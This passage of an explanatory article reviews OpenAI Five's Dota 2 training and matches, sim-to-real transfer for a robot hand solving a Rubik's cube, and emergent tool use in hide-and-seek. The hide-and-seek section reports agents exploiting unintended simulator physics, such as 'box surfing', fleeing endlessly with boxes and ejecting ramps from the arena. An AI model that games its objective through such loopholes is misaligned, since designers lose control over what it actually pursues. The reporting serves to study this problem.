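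It is harder to say why OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun. Besides needing no surgery, Rerun had the advantages of using the large LSTM from the start, never having to unlearn old rules, and following a simpler schedule of training settings. Later research suggests another possible cause, plasticity loss, in which a network gets worse at learning new things the longer it trains.

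Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes and changed the mazes between rounds of training. Agents that kept their parameters did worse in later rounds than agents trained from scratch each round, even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. Several methods that keep the weights small or pull them back towards their starting values reduced the problem. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), standard PPO also got worse during long training on a changing task, while modified versions maintained their performance much better.

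None of these experiments involved OpenAI Five, and their networks and tasks were far smaller. Rerun also faced constantly changing opponents, so plasticity loss would explain its advantage only if OpenAI Five's longer training or repeated changes had made the loss worse. Researchers are still working out what causes it. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links it to how widely a PPO agent varies its actions, but only for continuous actions such as motor forces, whereas OpenAI Five chose from discrete options.

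### How far ahead did the agent look?

Berner and colleagues measured the agent's time horizon as

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives after time H counts for about 37% of its full value. The half-lives in OpenAI's June 2018 post are about 0.69 times H for values of γ close to 1, so the two measures are easy to convert:

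| Training run | γ | Horizon H | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 post, initial value | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Start of the horizon experiment | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Rerun, final value | 0.99963 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| June 2018 post, final value | 0.9997 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, final value | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

The team took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued its training with different horizons, keeping one copy at 3 minutes as a control. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest ones tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

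A longer horizon could easily have made learning worse, because it makes the agent consider rewards that depend on thousands of later actions, which adds noise. OpenAI had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets long-term goals and another carries them out, but ordinary PPO was enough for Dota. The experiment started from an agent that already played well, so it doesn't show that an agent new to the game would benefit from such a long horizon. Rerun also overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of only 6 minutes, so the final increase to 14 minutes was evidently unnecessary for that level of play.

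In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for signs of long-term plans inside the network. They trained small additional networks to read the LSTM's state and predict future events, such as which building a hero would attack. The training data came in 34-second segments, and many of these events happened only after the segment had ended. In those cases, they used the small network's prediction at the end of the segment as the training target, much as a critic learns from its own later predictions.

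In tests on 1,000 self-play games, the decoder made correct predictions earlier when it used states from later in training. Its predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings reached their best accuracy by about version 10,000, while its predictions of enemy attacks improved until the end of training. In the first game against OG, the decoder predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base but dropped the prediction when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

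Raiman and colleagues showed that the LSTM's state contained information about events well beyond the two seconds through which training traced errors. They also concluded that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. An attack may be predictable because the agent has chosen a target, or because the positions on the map already make it likely. The state also predicted enemy attacks, which the agent did not plan. They did not report results for a decoder that received only the current observation, which would have been a useful comparison.

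The network also predicted its chance of winning, and OpenAI used this prediction to choose heroes. The system calculated the win probability for every possible pair of line-ups (4,900,896 in the final version) and picked the hero against which the opponents' best reply would help them least.

### The match record

OpenAI tried this drafting method in public on 5 August 2018, against a team of commentators and former professionals. The network predicted a 95% chance of victory after the first game's draft and 76% after the second's, and OpenAI Five won both games. For the third game, the audience chose a deliberately bad line-up for the agent. OpenAI (2018) reported that the predicted chance was 2.9%, and the agent lost. Three games are too few to show that such predictions are accurate, but they suggest that the choice of heroes could decide a match.

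| Date | Opponent | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

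OpenAI Five lost two games at The International later that August. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, which lasted about 51 and 45 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reported that both human teams took time to trap the bots in situations they lacked the skills to escape.

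Six days before the second defeat, OpenAI had changed the rules of its training games to give each team a single courier that opponents could kill. Previously every hero had an invulnerable courier, and the constant supply of healing items they delivered had encouraged non-stop attacks. OpenAI did not believe the change caused the defeats. Berner and colleagues later wrote that the team had also repeatedly changed the learning rate in those days, hoping for a last-minute improvement. They concluded that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings.

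The agent won all 12 of the listed games from October 2018 onward, including the two against OG, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International mainly to longer training. The April agent won 99.9% of its games against the August agent, but it had the advantage of playing on the version of Dota 2 it had trained on.

After beating OG twice, the agent could still have had weaknesses that other players might find, as visitors had quickly done with the solo bot in 2017. OpenAI therefore opened the system to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, for a win rate of 99.4%. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without them, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least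 one team beat it more than once.

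## How did a policy trained only in simulation control a real robot hand?

OpenAI Five played its matches in the same game it had trained in. Transfer was harder for the robot hand policy, which trained in a simulator that only roughly modelled the real hand. The policy's parameters stayed fixed while it controlled the real hand, so the policy could adapt to the hand only through its memory.

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand on sale since 2005. Twenty pairs of tendons drive its 24 joint movements. In the 2018 task, the hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation. It then immediately got a new target. The score was the number of targets reached in a row. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

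About 12 times a second, the policy chose one of 11 changes in angle for each of the 20 actuated joints. Like OpenAI Five, the network used separate outputs, one for each joint here, so it needed only 220 probabilities to represent all 11²⁰ combinations. A conventional controller, running about 1,000 times a second, then moved the joints to the chosen angles. The policy was rewarded mainly for bringing the block closer to the target.

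Sixteen motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the fingertips. Andrychowicz and colleagues used either markers or the camera-based vision network to get the block's position and orientation. They deliberately kept the hand's own touch and joint sensors out of the policy's inputs. Each touch sensor in this hand measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also changes with temperature and air pressure. A simulator can easily compute whether a finger touches the block, but not what such a sensor would read.

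### Randomizing the simulator

The simulator treated every contact as rigid and applied forces directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the joints of the real hand. A policy trained in a single simulation can learn to depend on such errors and then fail on the real hand. *Domain randomization* trains the policy in many versions of the simulation, so that it has to work in all of them.

The simulator randomly chose new physical properties at the start of each episode and kept them fixed until it ended. The block's size varied by up to 5% in either direction, friction by 30% and the masses of the block and hand by 50%. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its measured value. The team also added effects missing from the physics engine, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, markers that the cameras briefly lost, and small random pushes on the block.

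Randomization increased the simulated experience needed to learn to turn the block from about 3 years to about 100, and the training time from 1.5 hours to 50.

The properties stayed fixed within an episode, so a policy with memory could use its first few movements to infer how the current version of the hand and block behaved. The policy therefore included an LSTM, the same kind of memory layer as in OpenAI Five.

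### A better-informed critic

PPO's critic has to predict future reward, which is difficult from noisy measurements of a few positions. But the critic is used only during training, when the simulator can supply the exact simulated state. In an *asymmetric actor-critic*, the policy (the actor) receives only what the real robot can measure, while the critic also receives information available only in simulation.

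In the 2018 system, the policy took 22 numbers as input: the fingertip positions, the block's position, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The critic took 85, including the angle and speed of every joint and the block's speed, all without measurement noise.

This extra information affects the policy only through the advantage estimates. For instance, if the block is slipping, a critic that receives the block's exact speed can lower its prediction before the block falls. The algorithm is then less likely to penalize an action for a drop that had already begun. After training, the robot needs only the policy, so the critic's inputs no longer matter.

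### Ten trials for each policy

On the real hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials for each policy:

| Training | Source of the block's pose | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | Motion capture | 18.8 | 13 |
| Without observation noise | Motion capture | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Without physics randomization | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without the added effects | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 |
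| No randomizations | Motion capture | 1.1 | 0 |
| All randomizations | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Without observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| All, but no memory in the policy | Motion capture | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| All, but no memory in policy or critic | Motion capture | 4.6 | 3 |
| All, with the wrist locked | Motion capture | 26.4 | 28.5 |

The first five rows are the best evidence that randomization mattered. The team interleaved trials of those policies on the same robot, so wear on the hand would have affected them all. Neither varying the physics nor including the added effects was enough without the other. Noise in the observations mattered much more with the cameras than with motion capture, which is very precise.

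The evidence about memory is weaker, because the team tested those policies at different times and repairs often changed the hand in between. But the policy with memory also did better in simulation, except when nothing varied, in which case the two types performed equally well. That fits the idea that memory helped the policy adjust to the particular hand and block.

Scores in the ten trials behind the median of 13 ranged from 1 to 50. The same policy still did much better in simulation, with a median of 50. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist downward, which explains why locking the wrist helped. A policy retrained on an eight-sided prism reached a median of 5, and the team never got more than a few rotations in a row with a ball.

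### Automatic domain randomization

Choosing the ranges by hand took months of trial and error on the robot. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues replaced this work with ADR, which adjusts the ranges during training:

1. Start with a single environment, using values measured on the real robot. The lower and upper boundaries of every range are equal.
2. Pick one property and fix it at one of its boundaries. Draw all the other properties at random from their current ranges.
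3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches in a row. Repeat until there are 240 results for that boundary.
4. If the average is at least 20, move the boundary outward by one step. If it is 10 or less, move it inward. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Delete the 240 results and continue.

Take the size of the cube, which the simulator calculated as

$$x = x_0\,e^{0.15\lambda}$$

where x₀ is the normal size, about 5.7 cm, and λ is the number that ADR controls. At first both boundaries for λ are 0, so every cube is 5.7 cm wide. Suppose the policy averages 23 goals in the first 240 tests at the upper boundary. ADR moves that boundary up by its step of 0.02, and the largest cube becomes 5.72 cm. If the next average is 15, the boundary stays where it is. Suppose that much later the boundary has reached 0.60, for a cube of 6.24 cm, and the average is only 8. ADR then moves it back to 0.58.

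By the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, which corresponds to values of λ between about −1 and 1, or about 50 net steps in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The gradual widening also made learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, taken from four points in ADR's training. In simulation, these policies all learned more slowly than one trained with ADR, and wider ranges slowed learning more.

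ADR can vary only properties that the simulator contains. To imitate unknown effects, the team also created a small neural network with random parameters for each episode and used it to disturb the hand's movements and push the object. ADR controlled the strength of these disturbances. Policies trained with the random networks handled unfamiliar simulations better than policies trained against adversaries that were themselves trained to make the policy fail. Akkaya and colleagues attributed this to the random networks' greater variety.

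### The block again in 2019

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block, again with ten real trials for each policy. The table gives the typical width of a range in ADR's own units, calculated from the average logarithm of the widths that they reported:

| Policy | Typical range width | Training time | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
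| 2018 policy, original result | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Manual randomization | 0.71 at most | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.41 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 0.87 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 1.13 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | 1.36 | months | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | 1.48 | months | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

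The 2018 policy's fall from 18.8 to 4.0 shows how fragile the earlier success was. OpenAI had since extended the rubber on the fingertips, changed parts of the tendon system and rebuilt the cage around the hand. The policy was the same, but the randomization ranges it was trained on evidently no longer covered the altered hand.

The fairest test of ADR compares the large ADR policy with manual randomization, since both had the same training time, computing power and network. On the real hand, ADR averaged 13.3 and manual randomization averaged 2.7. The team had adjusted the manual ranges to the old hardware in 2018 but did not adjust them to the new hardware. The result therefore shows that ADR worked without this adjustment, but not that well-chosen manual ranges would have done worse.

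Akkaya and colleagues concluded that wider ranges lead to better transfer, but the table supports this only loosely. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. Between XL and XXL, the typical width grew by only 9% while the mean score doubled, so longer training, other changes to the system or luck must account for some of the improvement. With only ten trials, luck could have a large effect. The XXL policy's mean score was 13.2 higher than the original 2018 result, but the standard error of that difference is about 8.4.

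Improving the simulator also helped. Akkaya and colleagues added a better model of how two joints in each finger move together and adjusted the simulator to match recorded movements. On a simplified cube with two movable faces, the average number of rotations on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

### Keeping the skill when the network changes

The best policies trained for months, and the team kept changing the network during that time. As in the Dota 2 project, restarting after each change would have lost weeks or months of progress. New inputs were easy to add because the network turned each type of observation into a vector of 512 numbers and then summed the vectors. Changing the size or number of layers was harder, so the team used *policy cloning* for those changes.

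Cloning trains a new network, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher. The student controls the simulated hand, and at every step both networks compute action probabilities and value predictions for the situation the student has reached. Training reduces the differences between their outputs. When the student performs nearly as well as the teacher, ordinary PPO training resumes with the student.

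During cloning, the student chooses the actions, so it reaches situations caused by its own mistakes, and the teacher's probabilities are available there too. A student that learned only from recordings of the teacher would never practise recovering from those mistakes. If it let the cube slip in a way the teacher never did, it would be in a situation missing from its training data.

Both networks have to choose from the same actions. Unlike surgery, cloning also needs extra training before the new network reaches the old one's level.

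### Solving the cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to handle than a block. It has 26 outer pieces, and a face that is slightly out of line can stop the neighbouring faces from turning. The simulated cube's parts could move in 66 independent ways, and the team made only a rough attempt to match its physics to a real cube's.

The hand turned only the cube's top face, which was far easier than turning the others. To turn a different face, it first flipped the cube so that face was on top. The puzzle-solving software therefore gave the policy a list of flips and quarter turns.

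The vision network always estimated the cube's position and orientation. To measure how far each face had turned, the team used either a modified commercial cube with built-in sensors or the vision network. For the vision version, they cut a corner from each centre sticker, because a square sticker looks the same after a quarter turn. Motion capture tracked the fingertips in both setups.

In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it. Scrambling takes the same moves as solving, in reverse, and starting from a solved cube meant that no one had to prepare a correctly scrambled one each time. All ten trials of each policy used the same 43-step sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Nearly every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns, so this was close to the hardest possible case.

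| Policy | Face angles from | Mean steps | Median steps | At least half (22 steps) | Full (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization | Sensor cube | 1.8 | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensor cube | 3.8 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, XL | Sensor cube | 17.8 | 12.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Sensor cube | 26.8 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Vision only | 12.8 | 10.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

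With so few trials, the success rates are very uncertain. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. Of the best policy's other trials, one ended at step 42, one short of the full sequence, and two ended at step 22, the halfway mark. At the policy's average speed, a complete solution would take about seven minutes.

The policy often recovered from mistakes. If it turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back and tried again, and if a face was stuck, it often shifted its grip. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several flips and turns under each condition, but the team did not measure how much worse it performed.

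### Learning about the hand during a trial

Akkaya and colleagues suggested that ADR succeeds because its training environments are too varied for a network to memorize a separate solution for each one. The network may instead learn a general way to find out how the current environment behaves and adjust to it. They called this *emergent meta-learning*.

They tested this in simulation, using 10,000 trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. Then they disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips:

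- **Erasing the memory.** The next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. The risk of dropping the cube stayed close to zero.
- **Changing the physics.** The simulator drew new values for friction, size and the other properties. Flips became slower and drops more likely, and then both improved.
- **Disabling a joint.** Failures rose sharply and then became less common, but the policy did not fully recover its earlier performance.

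Erasing the memory is the least conclusive of these tests because the policy also needed its memory to follow the cube's motion. Its inputs included positions but no speeds. Changing the physics left the memory intact, and the new properties came from the same ranges as the old ones, so the average difficulty stayed the same. The recovery after that change is therefore good evidence that the policy was adapting. The timings included only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, difficult environments would have dropped out, and the remaining flips would have looked faster even without any learning.

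The team also tested whether the LSTM stored information about the environment by training small networks to predict from its state whether a property was above or below average. Accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial. It passed 80% for the cube's size within a few seconds but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The mass may matter little when a policy moves the cube slowly and deliberately.

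For the block, accuracy on size rose from 68% with the small ADR policy to 83% with the XL policy. This fits the idea that varied training encourages adaptation, though the XL policy also trained far longer.

There is less direct evidence from the real hand. It seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial, and also after the policy had been stuck on one face for a while, as if information about the cube had faded from the policy's memory. The team did not measure either effect.

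### Cheaper hands and faster simulators

Few laboratories could repeat this work at first. The Shadow hand costs more than $100,000 (Pei, 2026, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*), and OpenAI had trained its policies on hundreds of machines. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, did the block task on a much smaller budget. They used the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand, with three ordinary cameras and no motion capture.

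The largest saving came from the simulator. OpenAI's simulator ran on CPUs, but Handa and colleagues used NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, which runs on GPUs. Eight GPUs simulated 16,384 hands each. With manual randomization, they produced about 1.3 years of experience per hour, not far below the 2 years per hour that OpenAI got from 6,144 CPU cores in 2018. Training the best policy took 2.5 days.

The method was otherwise close to OpenAI's, with PPO, an LSTM, an asymmetric critic and a version of ADR. Handa and colleagues tested their best policy on three different days, with ten trials each day. They did not stop at 50 targets, and the longest run reached 112. Applying OpenAI's limit of 50 to all 30 trials makes the scores easier to compare:

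| Hand | Source of the block's pose | Wrist | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 2018 | Cameras | Free | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Shadow, 2018 | Motion capture | Locked | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Shadow, 2019 (ADR, XXL) | Motion capture | Free | 32.0 | 42 |
| Allegro, 2022 | Cameras | Locked | 21.4 | 17 |

Handa and colleagues beat OpenAI's camera-based result, though part of the improvement may come from locking the wrist, which had also helped the Shadow hand. Their targets were harder in one respect, because they included every orientation, while OpenAI's always had one face pointing straight up. It is unclear from the scores which system was better, but they show that the basic result did not depend on OpenAI's hand, simulator or software.

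ADR also helped on the Allegro Hand. With no limit on the score, the best ADR policy's daily average ranged from 20.8 to 27.8 over the three days, compared with 10.0 to 14.8 for the best policy trained with manually set ranges. But policies trained with identical settings and different random starting points could perform very differently on the real hand. Handa and colleagues also identified a weakness in ADR. It adjusts each range separately, so it doesn't track which combinations of properties are difficult, and the final ranges can depend on the order in which they grew.

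The hardware remained fragile. Cables on the fingers sometimes broke or burned, and the hand needed a few hours of rest after 10 to 15 trials.

Robot hands have since become much cheaper. Pei lists one with 22 independently driven joints for about $6,500 and open-source designs for a few hundred dollars. Until about 2024, researchers mostly trained complex hands on one task at a time in simulation, as OpenAI had done. Many projects now start from recordings of human hands, made with cameras or sensor gloves, and train larger models that cover many tasks. Pei finds little evidence so far that contact-heavy skills transfer directly between hands of different shapes, or that the systems stay reliable over long periods.

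Researchers still use reinforcement learning in simulation to train robot hands to turn objects. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) cites several recent approaches, including one that narrows the gap between simulation and reality with a learned model of how each joint moves. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares methods including ADR and DeXtreme on six real tasks, one of which is turning a cube 90 degrees with the fingertips. All the simulation-based methods it compares train with PPO, on a budget of 48 GPU-hours. Each task gets 50 real trials for each of three training runs, which is a much firmer basis for comparison than OpenAI's ten trials of a single policy.

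Researchers have also returned to touch sensing, which OpenAI left out in 2018. One solution is to reduce each sensor's reading to contact or no contact, which a simulator can reproduce easily. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that earlier work achieved reliable in-hand turning with such signals. But it describes the transfer of in-hand skills from simulation as "not fully addressed", whereas the same approach is already widely used in industry for walking robots. The main obstacles it names are the limits of touch sensors and of the models that predict how a hand's motors behave.

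## How did hide-and-seek agents come to use tools?

OpenAI's researchers set the robot hand's tasks, and ADR adjusted their difficulty. In hide-and-seek, each time one team found a strategy that worked, the other team had to find a way to counter it. Researchers call such a sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. Baker and colleagues used it to test whether agents would learn to use objects as tools without being rewarded for using them.

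### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena built on the MuJoCo physics engine. Each game has a new random layout of fixed walls and rooms, with three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated) and two movable ramps. At every step an agent can move and turn, grab a nearby object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

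A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation period, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if all of them are hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

The preparation period makes it hard to learn which actions helped. Suppose a hider locks a box at step 50. The first reward that could reflect this comes 47 steps later, and with the project's settings (γ = 0.998, λ = 0.95) its weight in the advantage estimate is

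$$(0.998 \times 0.95)^{47} \approx 0.08$$

As in Dota 2, most of the credit therefore has to come through the critic's predictions.

### The policy and the critic

An agent observes objects and other agents that are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also has 30 range sensors that measure distances all around it. Because the number of objects varies from game to game, the policy turns each visible object or agent into a separate vector of 128 numbers, using the same parameters for every object of the same type.

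A self-attention layer then compares these vectors and adds information to each from the others, giving more weight to those it treats as relevant. For example, the vector for a box might come to include the position of a nearby ramp. The network averages the results into a single vector, which has the same size however many objects there are and does not depend on their order. An LSTM with 256 units follows, and separate outputs give the probabilities for moving, grabbing and locking. Compared with a similar network that only averaged the vectors, the network with attention needed fewer games but took slightly longer to train, because attention requires more computation.

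The critic is a separate network that, like the robot hand's critic, receives the full simulated state during training. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agent could see and kept the same computing budget, training never got beyond the third of the six phases.

All agents used the same policy parameters, but each had its own observations and memory. Giving each agent separate parameters also led to all six phases, but required more experience.

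### Six phases

At first the agents moved at random. The seekers then learned to chase hiders and keep them in view, and the hiders learned to run away. Running was a poor defence, since the whole team lost its reward if the seekers could see even one hider.

The hiders responded by building forts. During the preparation period they pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and stayed inside. The seekers could not see through the boxes or unlock them, so chasing no longer earned them any reward.

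The seekers next learned to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in. In response, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation period and locking them there before building the fort elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues expected training to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 270 million more games, the seekers learned to bring an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then rode the box to the fort, which the researchers called "box surfing". The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

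This last defence was usually too much work for one hider to finish in time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered the defence, probably because smaller teams often ran out of time.

To identify the phases by more than watching games, Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, both during preparation and over the whole game:

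| Phase | First appeared after about | Main change in the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | start of training | – |
| Fort building | 25 million games | hiders move and lock more boxes during preparation |
| Ramp use | 100 million | ramps move more after preparation |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | hiders move and lock ramps during preparation |
| Box surfing | 380 million | boxes move slightly more after preparation |
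| Surf defence | 458 million | hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

The last game count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The boundaries between phases are approximate, and Baker and colleagues put ramp defence at 132 million games in a separate measurement. The statistics support the early phases well but are weaker evidence for box surfing, because the change was small and a box's total movement doesn't show where it went or whether an agent was on top of it.

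### Unforeseen uses of the physics

Box surfing worked because the simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. If an agent standing on a box grabbed it and pushed itself forward, the box moved too. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment allowed some of the strategies the agents found.

Packt, a technology publisher, listed other examples from OpenAI's announcement. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also found a way to use contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

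Baker and colleagues added the boundary penalty in direct response to such behaviour. In a simpler "quadrant" version of the game, agents also lost reward for taking objects outside. The researchers did not remove the movement rule that allowed box surfing, and the last two of their six phases depend on it. They left the general problem of how to build environments without such loopholes to future research.

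### Would curiosity have been enough?

Competition is not the only way to make an agent explore without rewarding particular skills. *Intrinsic motivation* gives it a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the version that Baker and colleagues mainly tested, the reward was

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

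The result depended on how situations were distinguished. When the count was based only on the boxes' positions, agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, the agents being tested moved boxes much less. An agent could then reach "new" situations without doing anything useful with an object. A second method, which rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, did only slightly better with the full observations.

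Baker and colleagues concluded that competition needs less human guidance as environments become more complex. In their experiment, counting visits worked poorly unless people chose what to count. But people had also chosen the rules of hide-and-seek, which made boxes and ramps useful, so competition still needed human design. The amount of movement is only a rough measure of skill, since the agents that moved boxes most did so without apparent purpose.

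### Did the skills transfer?

If the agents had learned general skills, those skills should have helped with other tasks. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to explore using counts of the states they had visited. In one task, which involved counting objects, they froze the policy and trained only a small network to predict the answer from the policy's memory.

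| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
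| Construction from a blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as training from scratch, but slower |

Shelter construction closely resembles building a fort, which the agents had practised for hundreds of millions of games, yet that practice gave them no advantage. Baker and colleagues suggested that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily, and that the improvements on other tasks came from better ways of representing the arena.

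OpenAI also repeated the comparison with policies saved during each of the six phases, and the results support this explanation. On lock and return, the phase-six policy did 20% better than the phase-one policy, so memory and navigation apparently improved with training. On the two construction tasks, the phase-one policy did about as well as the later ones, even though it was saved before the agents used any tools. On object counting, the phase-one policy did much better than every later policy.

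The agents tolerated small changes to their own game. The hiders' reward declined only gradually when there were more hiders or ramps than the agents had trained with (four to six hiders, or one or two extra ramps).

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to imitate the way evolution fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer results fit the first description better. Bowen Baker told the magazine that the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

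### How much of the tool use was "emergent"?

The agents' tool use was emergent in the sense that nobody rewarded it directly. The reward depended on who could see whom, and the boundary penalty kept the agents in the play area. But the environment made tool use likely by providing boxes that blocked the view, locks that opponents could not undo, time to build undisturbed, and ramps high enough to reach the top of a box. This is why the researchers expected the first four phases. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of one per team, could greatly increase the experience the agents needed.

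Baker and colleagues also simplified the environment step by step:

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
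| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concluded that random variation helps agents discover tools. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that walls mattered most. With walls, all six phases appeared even when the number of players and the boxes were fixed. In each of the first three settings, removing only the walls reduced the number of phases agents reached. In two of the settings that stopped at two phases, the hiders carried boxes as shields instead of building forts.

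Walls probably helped because a hider could close off a corner or doorway with one or two boxes, while a fort in an open room takes more. The quadrant version of the game fits this explanation, since agents still went through the first four phases even though the interior walls stayed in place and only the doors moved.

Competition gave each team a reason to take the next step. A ramp is useless to a seeker until the hiders are behind boxes, and hiding the ramps is pointless until seekers use them. This makes the role of competition very plausible, although none of the ablations tested it by training one team against an opponent that never improved. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a separate project, studied such questions more experimentally by changing the players' relative speed, the reward for staying out of sight and the map, and training new agents each time to find out which conditions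 caused which strategies.

Competition also did not reliably produce the tool use the designers had in mind. In one variant, seekers collected food and hiders had to stop them. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with elongated boxes. In another variant, hiders could eat food that reappeared at random places within a central area of the arena, so they needed a fort around the whole area. They built one when the area's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but ignored the food when the area's sides were a quarter as long.

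### Replications and the role of chance

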